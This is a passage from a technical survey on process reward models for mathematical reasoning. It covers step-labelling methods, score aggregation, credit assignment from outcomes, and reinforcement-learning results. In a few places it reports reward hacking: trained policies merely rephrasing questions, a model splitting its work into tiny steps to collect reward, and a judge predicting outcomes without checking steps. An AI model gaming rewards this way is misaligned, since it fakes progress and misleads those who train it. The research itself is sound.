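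| Monte Carlo, Qwen team's data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Model judge, Qwen team's data | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The middle two rows use the same solutions, so only the labels differ. The judge's labels were better for finding errors, and the human labels were better still, with less than a third as many examples. On the best-of-8 test, the last three rows rank in the reverse order, though the differences are small. None of the four PRMs beat a majority vote among the eight answers, which scored 66.2%.

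Overlooking a faulty step in a solution with a right answer doesn't lower a PRM's best-of-8 score. Zhang and colleagues therefore separately tested PRMs on the ProcessBench solutions that have right answers but faulty steps. The original Math-Shepherd PRM located the error in 14% of them, averaged over the four problem sets, and the PRM trained on PRM800K located it in 38%. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) also treats recognizing right answers and finding faulty steps as different abilities that need separate measurements.

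The two PRMs with Monte Carlo labels failed in different ways on OlympiadBench. The one trained on the Qwen team's data accepted only 41% of the correct solutions, as one would expect if its completer had often failed after sound steps. The one trained on Math-Shepherd's data accepted 94% of them but found only 7% of the errors.

Zhang and colleagues then kept only the solutions for which the judge and the Monte Carlo labels agreed on where the error was. About 40% of the data remained, and a PRM trained on it did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels. They used the same filter for the PRMs they released, which scored 73.5 with 7 billion parameters and 78.3 with 72 billion.

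They also tried counting a step as correct only if more than a minimum share of its continuations succeeded. Results got worse as they raised the minimum, so they recommend accepting a step if even one continuation succeeds. This accepts wrong steps like 11 + 2 = 13, but mislabelling sound steps apparently hurt results more. Other automatic labels may avoid some of this trade-off. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) scores steps by how far they move a model towards the known answer, and its labels beat Monte Carlo labels on all four parts of ProcessBench.

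General-purpose models now do well on the benchmark without special training. In October 2026, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues reported scores of 84.9 for Claude Sonnet 5, 84.7 for Claude Fable 5.1, 84.5 for Claude Opus 5 and 79.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's much older o1-mini scored 87.9 in Zheng and colleagues' original tests, but the two sets of scores are not directly comparable because the original tests required only the position of the first error, while the 2026 tests required a label on every step.

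Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model on PRM800K, and it scored 83.0. The same model trained on their Lean labels scored 74.9, although it did better than the PRM800K version on the other four benchmarks. They suspect the difference comes mainly from how each dataset treats a true statement that lacks a justification. Their labels count it as an error, while ProcessBench does so only if the gap affects the validity of the solution. They haven't tested this explanation directly, but the two labeling rules show that "correct" must be defined before anyone can label a step.

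### Combining step scores

To choose between solutions, developers have to turn several step scores into one. Suppose a PRM gives three steps scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95:

| Method | Score | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.684 | Every doubtful step lowers the total, so long solutions tend to score lower |
| Minimum | 0.8 | Only the weakest step counts |
| Mean | 0.883 | Many good steps can hide one bad one |
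| Sum | 2.65 | Every additional step raises the total |
| Last step | 0.95 | Earlier scores don't count |

The differences grow with the number of steps. If nine steps score 0.99 and one scores 0.05, the mean is still about 0.90, while the product is below 0.05. Lightman and colleagues used the product, and Wang and colleagues used the minimum. The choice mattered little for Lightman and colleagues' PRM. When it selected from 1,860 solutions per problem, its pick was correct 78.2% of the time with the product and 77.6% with the minimum.

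The product has a clear meaning if each score is the probability that a step is correct given that all the earlier ones were. Multiplying these probabilities then gives the chance that the whole solution is correct. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, built a reward model around this rule. It predicts h(t), the probability that the solution first goes wrong at step t, given that it hasn't gone wrong before. The chance that a solution with T steps never goes wrong is

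S(T) = (1 − h(1)) · (1 − h(2)) · … · (1 − h(T))

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and each term log(1 − h(t)) can serve as the reward for one step. These terms are never positive, so a model can't raise its total by adding steps, as it could with a sum of the raw scores.

Monte Carlo scores need different treatment because each one already estimates the chance of eventually reaching the right answer. Suppose half of the continuations succeed after the first step, 90% succeed after the second, and the third step states the right answer. The scores are 0.5, 0.9 and 1, so their product is only 0.45 even though the answer is right. Zhang and colleagues on the Qwen team compared label sources and found that using only the last score to choose between solutions worked better for PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, while the product and the minimum worked better for PRMs trained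 on human or judge labels.

A PRM that uses only its last score works much like an outcome reward model, since it judges a solution by how likely the final answer is to be right. Some PRMs tend toward this behavior even with other scoring methods, such as taking the lowest step score. In four of the published PRMs that Zhang and colleagues examined, the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40% of responses, so it often depended on the answer rather than the reasoning.

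### Three things a step label can mean

A step label can indicate one of three things: whether the step is correct, whether it makes a right final answer likely, or whether its confidence is warranted by what came before. PRM800K's labels mostly indicate correctness, although a positive label also requires progress. Monte Carlo labels indicate how likely a right final answer is. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model trained on them is therefore a value model, which predicts future success and does not check the current step.

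HumblePRM labels a trace's description of an image separately from its judgment of whether that description supports a conclusion. Reddy and colleagues grade the judgment against the description, even if the description is wrong. If a trace mistakes a prop gun for a real one and then reasons consistently from that, the description gets a negative label and the judgment a positive one. If a trace correctly notes that an object is obscured but declares the scene clearly safe, the labels are reversed. To get these labels cheaply, Reddy and colleagues instructed models to write traces with an error in exactly one of the two parts. These deliberate errors may differ from those models make on their own.

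The table applies the three meanings to traces from the notebook problem. Trace A solves the problem correctly, and trace B reaches 3 through bad arithmetic. Trace E answers a version that leaves out the pen's price. The trace notes that the price is missing, assumes a price of 2 euros anyway, and answers 3.

| Trace | Is the step correct? | Does it make the right answer likely? | Is its confidence warranted? |
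|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes, throughout | Yes, throughout | Yes |
| B | No, from 11 + 2 = 13 | Rarely after 11 + 2 = 13, but almost always after 13 − 4 = 9 | Yes, in giving a definite answer, because the question supplies every number needed |
| E | The arithmetic is correct, but the assumed price is an error if the labels cover assumptions | Depends on the answer key | No, because a definite answer follows a remark that the price is missing |

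The unexplained subtraction in B is a fault in the reasoning, but a Monte Carlo label would reward it because it brings the solution back to 9. The confidence label also misses the fault, because B correctly treats the question as having a definite answer and its mistake is in the calculation. A stricter version of that label could penalize the subtraction because nothing before it supports taking away 4.

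ProcessBench counts unwarranted assumptions as errors, so an annotator following its definition would mark the assumed price in trace E as wrong. A Monte Carlo label would depend on the answer key. If the key is "cannot be determined", nearly all continuations from the assumed price will fail, and the step will get a low score. If the key is still the original answer of 3, nearly all of them will succeed. The accurate remark that the price is missing could then score lower than the assumption, because some continuations from the remark would decline to answer. Only the confidence label can identify a fault in E's answer without an answer key or a rule about assumptions, because it is based on comparing the answer with the earlier text of the trace.

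## Can step-level credit be recovered from outcomes alone?

Outcome labels are much cheaper than step labels, so researchers have tried to infer step scores from outcomes. In theory, this can work well if each outcome is the sum of the rewards for its steps. An answer check often doesn't meet that condition, because it can give full marks to a solution with bad steps.

### Learning step rewards from totals

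Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, compared two learners that receive the same trajectories, all written in advance by one policy. One learner sees a reward for every step, and the other sees only each trajectory's total. The second learner can still use methods designed for the first:

1. Split the trajectories into two halves.
2. On the first half, find the step-reward function whose sums come closest to the recorded totals, by least squares.
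3. Use that function to fill in step rewards for the second half, and train on them with any method that needs step rewards.

Their main theorem limits how badly the learned rewards can misjudge a policy π:

|J_learned(π) − J(π)| ≲ H^(3/2) · √( C · log(|R| / δ) / n )

J(π) is policy π's average total reward under the true rewards, and J_learned(π) is the same average under the learned rewards. The dataset has n trajectories, and the horizon H is the number of steps in each. |R| is the number of reward functions the learner considers, which must include the true one. The bound fails with probability at most δ, and ≲ means the bound omits a constant factor.

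C measures state-action coverage, where a state is the situation in which the policy takes a step. For each step in each state, the ratio is how often π takes that step there divided by how often it appears there in the data, and C is the largest such ratio. If π takes a step in 10% of its trajectories and the step appears in 1% of those in the data, the ratio is 10. If the step never appears in the data, C is infinite and the theorem guarantees nothing.

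The number of trajectories needed to reduce the error to ε grows with H³C/ε², so doubling the number of steps, H, multiplies the data requirement by eight. A learner that sees step rewards also needs a number proportional to C/ε² in the worst case, so seeing only totals adds a factor that is polynomial in H, not exponential. Still, for one existing algorithm, the guarantee with totals requires H³ times as many trajectories as the guarantee with step rewards, or 1,000 times as many for ten steps. Jia and colleagues leave open whether a better analysis could shrink this gap.

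The relative value of steps can be inferred from total rewards. Suppose every solution starts with step P or Q and continues with U or V, and the rewards for U and V don't depend on the first step. In the data, P then U totals 1, P then V totals 0.6, and Q then U totals 0.7. Replacing U with V lowers the total by 0.4, so Q then V must total 0.3, even though no solution in the data combines them.

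The main difficulty in the proof is that errors can cancel. A learner might overrate the first half of every trajectory and underrate the second half, get all the recorded totals right, and still misjudge a policy that combines the halves differently. Cancellation is limited if many beginnings lead to the same state and many endings follow from it. An ending that cancels the error in one beginning would not cancel a different error in another, so some totals would be wrong.

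In a language model, however, the state usually includes all the text so far, so different openings never lead to the same state, and U after P counts as a different step from U after Q. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that state-action coverage then essentially reduces to trajectory coverage, which compares how often π and the data produce an entire trajectory. Suppose a solution involves 20 choices between two options, the data split evenly at each, and π always takes the first. C is 2 if the state doesn't record earlier choices, but 2²⁰, or about a million, if it contains the whole text. The usual guarantees for step rewards depend on the same C, so the comparison between the two learners still holds, but neither guarantee is much use when C is this large. A language model might do better than these bounds suggest by recognizing similar steps in different texts.

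The theorem also extends to preference pairs, both for a separate reward model and for DPO. These bounds include an extra factor of V·e^(2V), where V is the largest possible total reward. The factor is about 7 when V is 1 and about 110,000 when V is 5. It grows this quickly because raters almost always choose a response that is far better than the other, so their choices provide little information about the size of the gap. Earlier analyses of DPO relied on trajectory coverage. The new bound improves on them most in settings such as robotics, where different histories can lead to the same state.

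All of these guarantees apply to data collected in advance. GRPO samples new responses throughout training, and Jia and colleagues leave that case to future work.

### Why advantages work as step rewards and Q-values can mislead

Monte Carlo labeling also turns outcomes into step scores. A step's Q-value under a policy μ is the expected reward if μ takes all the later steps. The step's advantage under μ is its Q-value minus the expected reward if μ continues from just before the step.

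Jia and colleagues prove that the advantages of any policy μ can serve as step rewards. The expected sum of these rewards under a policy π is J(π) − J(μ), where J is a policy's expected true reward. Since J(μ) doesn't depend on π, the policy that maximizes this sum also maximizes expected true reward.

Q-values don't have this property. Each one already includes the rewards for later steps, so adding them up counts some rewards more than once. In the counterexample from the proof, a learner first goes left or right and earns nothing for that move. On the left it can then choose a reward of 1 or 0, and on the right 2/3 or 1/2. The policy μ goes left and always takes the worse option on either side. The table shows the totals for a learner that takes the better option each time:

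| Route | True rewards | Q-values under μ | Advantages under μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Right | 0 + 2/3 = 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

A learner rewarded with Q-values goes right and earns 2/3 instead of 1, because its rewards count both the 1/2 that μ would have earned on the right and the 2/3 that the learner earns there. Monte Carlo labels estimate Q-values, so using them directly as step rewards risks the same double counting. Choosing among finished solutions by their last label alone avoids this, because it doesn't add labels together.

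### Flaws that the outcome doesn't record

Advantages divide the credit for an outcome among the steps, but they can't identify a flaw that the outcome doesn't reflect. Trace A solves the notebook problem correctly, while trace B reaches the same answer through two bad steps. Suppose a policy succeeds 50% of the time from the start, 90% after reaching 9, and 10% after reaching 13.

| Trace | Step | Chance of a right answer afterwards | Advantage |
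|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 − 2 = 9 | 0.9 | +0.4 |
| A | 9 ÷ 3 = 3 | 1 | +0.1 |
| B | 11 + 2 = 13 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| B | 13 − 4 = 9 | 0.9 | +0.8 |
| B | 9 ÷ 3 = 3 | 1 | +0.1 |

Both traces total 0.5, and B's unexplained subtraction earns the largest reward in the table.

The theorem of Jia and colleagues doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the recorded outcome equals the sum of the true step rewards. If the true reward were −1 for each unsound step, A should total 0 and B should total −2. An answer check gives both the same score, so step rewards fitted to its records will also give A and B the same total. More data would make the estimate of that total more precise but wouldn't correct it.

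Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, study this kind of ambiguity in general. If two reward functions produce the same preferences between trajectories, no amount of preference data can tell them apart. One way to construct such a pair is potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ to every state and changes each step's reward to

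r′ = r + Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

This version leaves out discounting of later rewards. Over a whole trajectory, the added terms cancel except at the two ends. If all responses to a question start from the same state and Φ is 0 at the end, the change shifts their totals equally, so it doesn't affect how they compare. Individual step rewards can still change a lot.

Skalse and colleagues point out that this ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result when we use it. Potential shaping doesn't change which policy is best, so it causes no problem if we only want that policy, but it matters much more if we want to know which step was wrong.

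### Step scores from a model's own probabilities

The implicit reward that DPO gives a response is a sum over its tokens, so it splits into a score for each token. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, show what this score means for an optimal policy π*:

β log [ π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ] = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)

Here a is the token, s is the text before it and s′ is the text with the token added. V is the expected future reward under the best policy, minus the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. A token's score is therefore its own reward plus the change in V from s to s′. This has the same form as potential-based shaping, so preference data don't determine how much of the score comes from each term.

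To test whether a DPO-trained model assigns credit sensibly, Rafailov and colleagues inserted two errors into a summary of a Reddit post. The post described a job offer of $38,000 for an entry-level position, and the altered summary changed these details to $250,000 and a management position. Both errors stood out in the model's token scores, while the other tokens kept similar scores. This is encouraging, but they describe the evidence as qualitative and call for larger studies.

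Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, turned the idea into a general method for training a PRM. They train an outcome reward model whose score for a response is β log [ π(y) / π_ref(y) ], using only labels for whole solutions. The score for step t is then

r_t = β log [ π(y_t | x, y₁ … y_{t−1}) / π_ref(y_t | x, y₁ … y_{t−1}) ]

A step that training has made twice as likely scores 0.69β, and one that it has made half as likely scores −0.69β. The running total up to step t has a useful interpretation:

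r₁ + … + r_t = β log E[ exp( r(y) / β ) ]

E averages over all the ways the reference policy might finish the solution, and r(y) is the implicit reward of the finished solution. The result lies between the mean and maximum reward of those completions. Yuan and colleagues argue that it could therefore be more accurate than Monte Carlo labels, since soft labels estimate the mean, which can be too low, and hard labels estimate the maximum, which is too high.

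However, the equation doesn't guarantee accurate step scores. It holds for any two language models, even untrained ones, because r(y) is the model's own implicit reward, not the real outcome. The scores are useful only if training makes r(y) track real outcomes and this relationship extends to unfinished solutions.

Yuan and colleagues trained PRMs on eight solutions to each of 33,000 maths problems, then used each PRM to choose among 4, 16 or 64 solutions written by three models. Averaged over these settings, the version trained with DPO's loss picked a right answer 50.4% of the time. Their reimplementation of Math-Shepherd, which uses Monte Carlo labels, scored 47.8%. A version trained with cross-entropy, a standard classification loss, scored 48.4% and used about 1/39 of Math-Shepherd's computation for data collection and training. A third version, trained with the KTO loss, scored 45.7%,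 below Math-Shepherd.

Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels didn't improve the DPO version. Yuan and colleagues warn against concluding that step labels are useless, because these labels were noisy and a better training method might have made use of them.

Choosing a solution with a right answer is also an easier test than finding a bad step. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, trained an implicit PRM from Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 197,000 solutions. It scored 41.5 on ProcessBench, the test of finding the first error in a solution, while the original model scored 63.8 when asked to check each step. Other researchers have questioned how reliable implicit scores are for single steps. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) cites theoretical work suggesting that token-level scores fit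 the training data but often generalize poorly, and *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) proposes a method to make implicit scores more faithful.

*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui et al., 2025) introduces PRIME, which uses an implicit PRM during reinforcement learning. After a verifier checks the policy's answers, PRIME updates the PRM on the results and uses it to score every token. The policy's advantage combines these token scores with the outcome reward, each measured against the average of the other responses to the same question (*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, 2024). Because each update uses the policy's latest responses, the PRM keeps up as the policy changes.

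Cui and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter maths model that they had already trained on example solutions, and PRIME improved its average score on several reasoning benchmarks by 15.1%. The resulting model beat Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on seven benchmarks with a tenth of the training data. Hugging Face's *Eurus-2-7B-PRIME* page lists 230,000 example solutions for the new model and 2.5 million for Qwen's. It also lists 618,000 examples for training Qwen's reward model, while the new model needed no separate reward-model data. The 15.1% includes whatever the policy learned from the outcome reward, so it doesn't measure how much the token scores contributed.

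Training a reward model may even be unnecessary. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) compares the probabilities from a model trained with reinforcement learning to those from its base model, and uses the log-ratio as a step score. When an agent's actions have partly random results, this ratio is no longer an exact reward, because the changes in expected value don't cancel over the trajectory as they do for plain text.

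### Measuring progress with another policy

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, give each step credit for progress, meaning how much it changes the chance of eventually reaching a right answer. They measure this chance with a separate policy, called the prover, and weight step a in state s by

Q^π(s, a) + α · A^μ(s, a)

where π is the policy in training, μ is the prover and α sets how much progress counts. The first term comes from the final outcome and the second is the step's advantage under the prover.

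Using π as its own prover would add nothing, because standard policy-gradient training already credits each step, on average, with its advantage under π. A prover that is too weak also doesn't help, because it fails after almost any step, and one that is too strong succeeds after almost any step, so both give advantages close to zero.

One way to build a prover is to sample K responses from π and keep the best. If π succeeds with probability Q, this prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − Q)^K. Suppose a step raises π's chance of success from 10% to 20%. With K = 4, the prover's chance rises from 34% to 59%, so the step's value is easier to see, but with K = 32 it rises only from 96.6% to 99.9%. In experiments with a 2-billion-parameter model, Setlur and colleagues found that K = 4 worked better for guiding a search than K = 2 or K = 32.

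Jia and colleagues proved that using any prover's advantages as rewards preserves the best policy, but these experiments show that the choice of prover affects how quickly a learner finds it. Weaker provers can be better. For example, a 9-billion-parameter prover helped a 27-billion-parameter model more than a 27-billion-parameter prover did. When Setlur and colleagues instead used the Q-values of strong provers as rewards, the trained policies only rephrased the question. Every rephrasing earned a high reward because a strong prover could still succeed after it.

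Searching with progress scores was more than 8% more accurate than choosing among complete solutions with an outcome reward model, and reinforcement learning with progress scores also beat training on outcomes alone. But Setlur and colleagues reject the idea that these step rewards should mainly measure correctness, because a model may need trivial or even incorrect steps to discover a right answer. By their standard, rewarding trace B for subtracting 4 is reasonable if that step makes a right answer more likely.

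### Training a step judge on final answers

TIPS, which Fan and colleagues published in September 2026, trains a model to judge solution steps but rewards only its verdict on the final answer. The model reads a problem and a solution, writes out its reasoning, labels each step as valid or invalid, and predicts whether the final answer is right. It earns 1 if that prediction is correct and 0 otherwise. GRPO applies the same advantage to everything the model wrote, including the step labels. Careful checking should lead to better predictions, so training should reinforce it.

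With 3,200 outcome-labelled solutions, TIPS raised Qwen3-4B-Thinking from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench. This beat a 72-billion-parameter PRM trained on step labels, which scored 78.3. Qwen3-4B-Instruct went from 63.8 to 77.7. Two experiments with the Instruct model help to explain the gain:

- When the judge had to give its labels without reasoning first, its score started at 47.5 and rose by only 0.7 points.
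- When Fan and colleagues trained the model to solve maths problems instead of judging solutions, its ProcessBench score fell slightly to 62.8, so better problem-solving alone doesn't account for the improvement.

Two annotators with doctoral-level training also reviewed 60 of the Instruct judge's assessments. The judge found the first error in 47 cases and explained it correctly in 38 of those.

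Fan and colleagues support the method with a lower bound on how much the judge's reasoning reveals about the steps:

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P) − H(D | Y, R)

The left side is the information that the reasoning Z provides about the true step labels Y, beyond the judge's initial reading R. On the right, H(D | R) is the uncertainty about the outcome D before any reasoning. The bound subtracts a term that depends on the judge's error rate P, then the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain even if the step labels were known. If the outcome starts as a coin toss (1 bit), the judge is wrong 10% of the time (0.47 bits), and the remaining uncertainty is 0.1 bits, then the reasoning must provide at least 0.43 bits of information about the step labels.

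The bound can't exceed one bit, because the outcome is only right or wrong. Locating the first error among eight equally likely steps takes three bits, so the bound alone can't explain the ProcessBench scores. Much of the judge's ability to find errors must come from elsewhere. The base models could already find many errors, and their prompt included an instruction to mark any incorrect or unsupported step as invalid. The reward doesn't enforce that instruction. For trace B, a judge that accepts the bad steps gets the same reward as one that flags them, as long as both predict that the final answer is right.

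A judge can also learn to predict outcomes without checking the steps properly. When Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with TIPS, its outcome predictions improved quickly, but its ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell. A version of the same model that had learned from the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, improved at both. The gains were smaller when the task was to judge agents that use tools, where three models improved by 2.5 to 5.4 points on average at finding the first bad step. An agent can fail because of an action it never took, and then the outcome is weak evidence about the steps it did take.

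## Does grading the steps produce better reasoning than grading the answer?

Researchers have measured "better reasoning" in three ways: how often a model's final answer is right, how often the steps behind a right answer are sound, and how well a reward model picks the best of many solutions. The first two measure the policy, which is the model that writes the solutions, and the third measures the reward model, which can improve while the policy stays the same. Step-level grading helps most clearly with picking solutions. When it is used to train a policy, its effect on final answers ranges from large gains to large losses, and few of these training experiments also checked the steps.

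### Grade-school maths: similar answers, sounder steps

Uesato and colleagues made the first thorough comparison in 2022, using a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K's grade-school math problems. They measured final-answer error, the share of problems with a wrong answer, and trace error, the share of right-answer solutions in which human raters found at least one wrong step. Trace B, which reaches the right price for a notebook through bad arithmetic, would count toward trace error.

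Uesato and colleagues trained one policy using only final answers. Starting from a prompt with five worked examples, it generated 96 solutions to each problem, trained on those with correct answers, and repeated the cycle. Another policy learned to imitate the human-written solutions in GSM8K, which the researchers count as process supervision because every step is an example to copy. They also trained policies on solutions or steps chosen by an outcome or process reward model. In the final test, each policy generated 96 solutions per problem, and a majority vote or a reward model selected one.

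| How the policy learned | What picked the solution | Final-answer error (%) | Trace error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Imitation | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Final answers | ORM | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Imitation | ORM | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Imitation | PRM | 14.1 | 3.5 |
| ORM's choices | ORM | 13.8 | 5.5 |
| Imitation, then ORM's choices | ORM | 12.7 | 3.4 |
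| Imitation, then PRM's choices | PRM | 12.9 | 3.8 |

The policy trained on final answers came within two percentage points of the imitation-trained policy on final-answer error, with only one to four tokens of supervision per question instead of hundreds. But its steps were worse, with a trace error of 19.8% compared with 11.4%. One of its solutions reached the right answer but included the statement "there are 2 days in a day". Both trace error rates are imprecise because the raters often disagreed. If both raters had to mark an error, the rates would be 7.9% for the policy trained on final answers and 4.8% for the imitation-trained policy. If one rater was enough, they would be 31.7% and 18.0%.

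These large differences come from comparing imitation with reinforcement learning, so they don't isolate the effect of step labels. The comparisons between an ORM and a PRM come closer, and they show only small differences. The PRM gave slightly lower trace error than the ORM when used to choose among the imitator's solutions, but slightly higher after reinforcement learning. These comparisons were also a fairly weak test of step labels, since the PRM learned from only 1,560 labelled solutions and started from the ORM's parameters.

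Picking from 96 solutions can hide differences between the policies. When each policy wrote one solution, taking the likeliest token every time, the imitator's final-answer error was 41.1%. Further training on the ORM's choices reduced that error the most, to 31.2%, compared with 34.4% for training on the PRM's choices and 35.0% for training on final answers.

Uesato and colleagues suspect that their ORM learned to check steps, even though it was trained only on whether final answers were right, because recognizing a correct step is easier for a model than working out the final answer. The ORM's scores for individual steps agreed with human step labels 85% of the time and with the outcome labels only 77% of the time. They warn that this may depend on the type of problem, because wrong steps in grade-school maths rarely lead to right answers. On Olympiad-level problems, where ProcessBench's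 annotators found faulty steps in many solutions with right answers, an ORM would be much less likely to learn to recognize correct steps.

### Picking the best of many solutions

Lightman and colleagues used harder problems and far more step labels, the 800,000 in PRM800K. Their PRM picked a correct answer for 78.2% of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, while their ORM did only slightly better than a majority vote. The PRM's lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from. They trained no policy by reinforcement learning, so these results don't show whether the PRM would also train a better policy than the ORM.

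They also tested both reward models on 234 questions from exams published after the base model's training data was collected. Choosing among 100 solutions to each question, the PRM got 72.9% right, the ORM 63.8% and a majority vote 61.3%. The ORM's lead over the vote came entirely from the AMC, a set of maths competitions, where it scored 49.1% against 32.8%. On the advanced high-school exams in calculus, chemistry and physics, the ORM did worse than the vote, while the PRM beat the vote on all three.

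Their two large reward models had learned from different solutions. The ORM's training set was about ten times as large, while the PRM's consisted mostly of convincing wrong solutions. To make a fairer comparison, Lightman and colleagues trained small reward models on identical solutions and changed only the labels:

- The large PRM labelled each step.
- The large PRM gave one verdict on the whole solution.
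- A program checked the final answer.

Step labels gave the best results at every dataset size, followed by the large PRM's verdicts on whole solutions, then final-answer checks. The large PRM produced both the step labels and the whole-solution verdicts, so the gap between them is good evidence that the placement of labels matters when training a reward model. The whole-solution verdicts did better than final-answer checks because the large PRM can reject solutions like trace B, which a final-answer check approves.

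All of these scores depend on final answers, so they don't measure how often the chosen solutions were sound throughout. Selecting with a PRM also doesn't guarantee an advantage, since none of the PRMs in the Qwen team's comparison of label sources beat a majority vote.

### Rewarding steps during reinforcement learning

In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) tested step rewards on the policy itself. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on GSM8K with GRPO and varied only the reward. Their process reward is the share of the model's steps that match a calculation in the dataset's worked solution, with a penalty for solutions much longer than the dataset's. They used no learned PRM. Trace A would earn full marks, and trace B would lose credit for 11 + 2 = 13. A valid solution could also lose credit if it took a different route from the worked one.

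They also mixed this reward with a check of the final answer. The table shows accuracy on 1,319 test questions. For a set of 45, it also shows the share of traces that were logically well formed and how far their length differed from the number of steps in the worked solution.

| Process / outcome weight | Accuracy (%) | Valid traces | Difference in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 63.73 | 0.22 | 6.49 |
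| 90 / 10 | 61.10 | 0.60 | 3.49 |
| 50 / 50 | 57.40 | Not reported | Not reported |
| 10 / 90 | 49.30 | Not reported | Not reported |
| 0 / 100 | 53.75 | 0.40 | 3.64 |

Process rewards alone gave the best accuracy, almost 10 points above outcome rewards, but the fewest valid traces, about 10 of 45 compared with 18 for outcome rewards. This contradicts the claim in the study's abstract that process-only training produces more valid steps. GPT-4o, which classified the errors, often found contradictions in the process-only model's long traces. Giving the final answer 10% of the weight lowered accuracy by less than 3 points and raised the number of valid traces to about 27.

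This is the reverse of the 2022 pattern, in which process supervision improved the steps but barely changed the answers. The evidence is weak, though, because it comes from only 45 questions and one training run per version. Palandye and colleagues describe the accuracy gap as indicative. The process reward also used extra information, a human-written solution to each training problem. The last calculation in such a solution usually produces the answer, so even the process-only reward gave some credit for correct answers.

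### Letting the final answer take priority

A learned PRM makes mistakes, while a final-answer check on maths problems is usually reliable. Several methods from 2026 therefore rely on the check whenever possible and use the PRM for what the check misses.

*Save the Good Prefix* (Liu et al.) uses a PRM only to locate the first error in an incorrect solution. Its method, Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO), gives every token in a correct solution a value of 1. In an incorrect solution, tokens before the first error get 0.5 and the rest get 0. VPPO then subtracts the average value of the responses in the group.

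Suppose a group of four responses contains trace A, which solves the notebook problem; trace G, which correctly computes 11 − 2 = 9 but then divides wrongly; and two wrong solutions with no correct steps. If the correct step makes up half of G, the responses' average values are 1, 0.25, 0 and 0, and the group average is about 0.31. A's tokens get an advantage of 0.69, G's correct step gets 0.19, and G's wrong division gets −0.31. GRPO would penalize both of G's steps equally.

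In training, the model exploited this reward by splitting its early work into many tiny steps. Liu and colleagues reduced the problem by giving no extra reward for the last part of the correct opening, a stretch as long as the question. In an example as short as G, this would leave nothing to reward, so the method makes sense mainly for long solutions.

VPPO beat GRPO by an average of 1.7, 1.4 and 1.9 points across eight maths benchmarks on three Qwen3 models with 4 or 8 billion parameters. It also added 2.5 to 6.6 points to the share of problems from two AIME competitions that the models could solve at least once in 128 attempts. So it also helped with problems that the models couldn't already solve fairly reliably.

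A simpler use of a PRM did worse than using no PRM. When Liu and colleagues averaged the PRM's step scores and mixed the result into the final-answer reward, all three models scored 1.4 to 3.1 points below GRPO. Although the PRM grades every step, averaging the grades gives every token in a response the same advantage, so the reward no longer shows where the error is but still includes the PRM's mistakes.

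*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) restricts the use of the PRM further. It applies ordinary GRPO if any of the sampled answers to a question is right, and uses the PRM only when all of them are wrong and GRPO would provide no training signal. Each step then gets the sum of its own PRM score and the scores of all later steps, so scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 become 1.8, 0.9 and 0.1. The method compares these sums with the group average to get a separate advantage for each step.

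Agrawal and colleagues report average improvements over GRPO of about 20% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one. These figures average the relative gain on each benchmark, so an increase from 6.67% to 10% on AIME, which is one more problem out of 30, counts as a gain of about 50%. In percentage points, the average improvements are 3.0 and 1.6. Their other tests help to show where the gain comes from:

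| Training signal | Average score, 1.5B (%) | Average score, 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Final-answer check (GRPO) | 24.8 | 42.0 |
| PRM score for the whole response | 10.0 | 40.9 |
| PRM score for the whole response, only when all answers are wrong | 26.7 | Not reported |
| PRM scores for each step, on every question | 21.7 | Not reported |
| PRM scores for each step, only when all answers are wrong (VeriGate) | 27.8 | 43.6 |

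Most of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's gain comes from using the PRM only when the final-answer check gives no training signal. With that restriction, a single PRM score for the whole response adds 1.9 points to GRPO's result, and scoring each step separately adds another 1.1. Without it, both kinds of PRM reward do worse than GRPO. Dr. GRPO, a variant that changes how GRPO normalizes rewards, scored 26.6 without a PRM, so some of the benefit may not require one.

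*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supports the same general approach. Its method uses PRM scores to compare solutions with the same outcome, rather than as a target to maximize. It also corrects for a PRM's tendency to overrate wrong solutions and gives less weight to unstable step scores. The method improved accuracy on several maths benchmarks.

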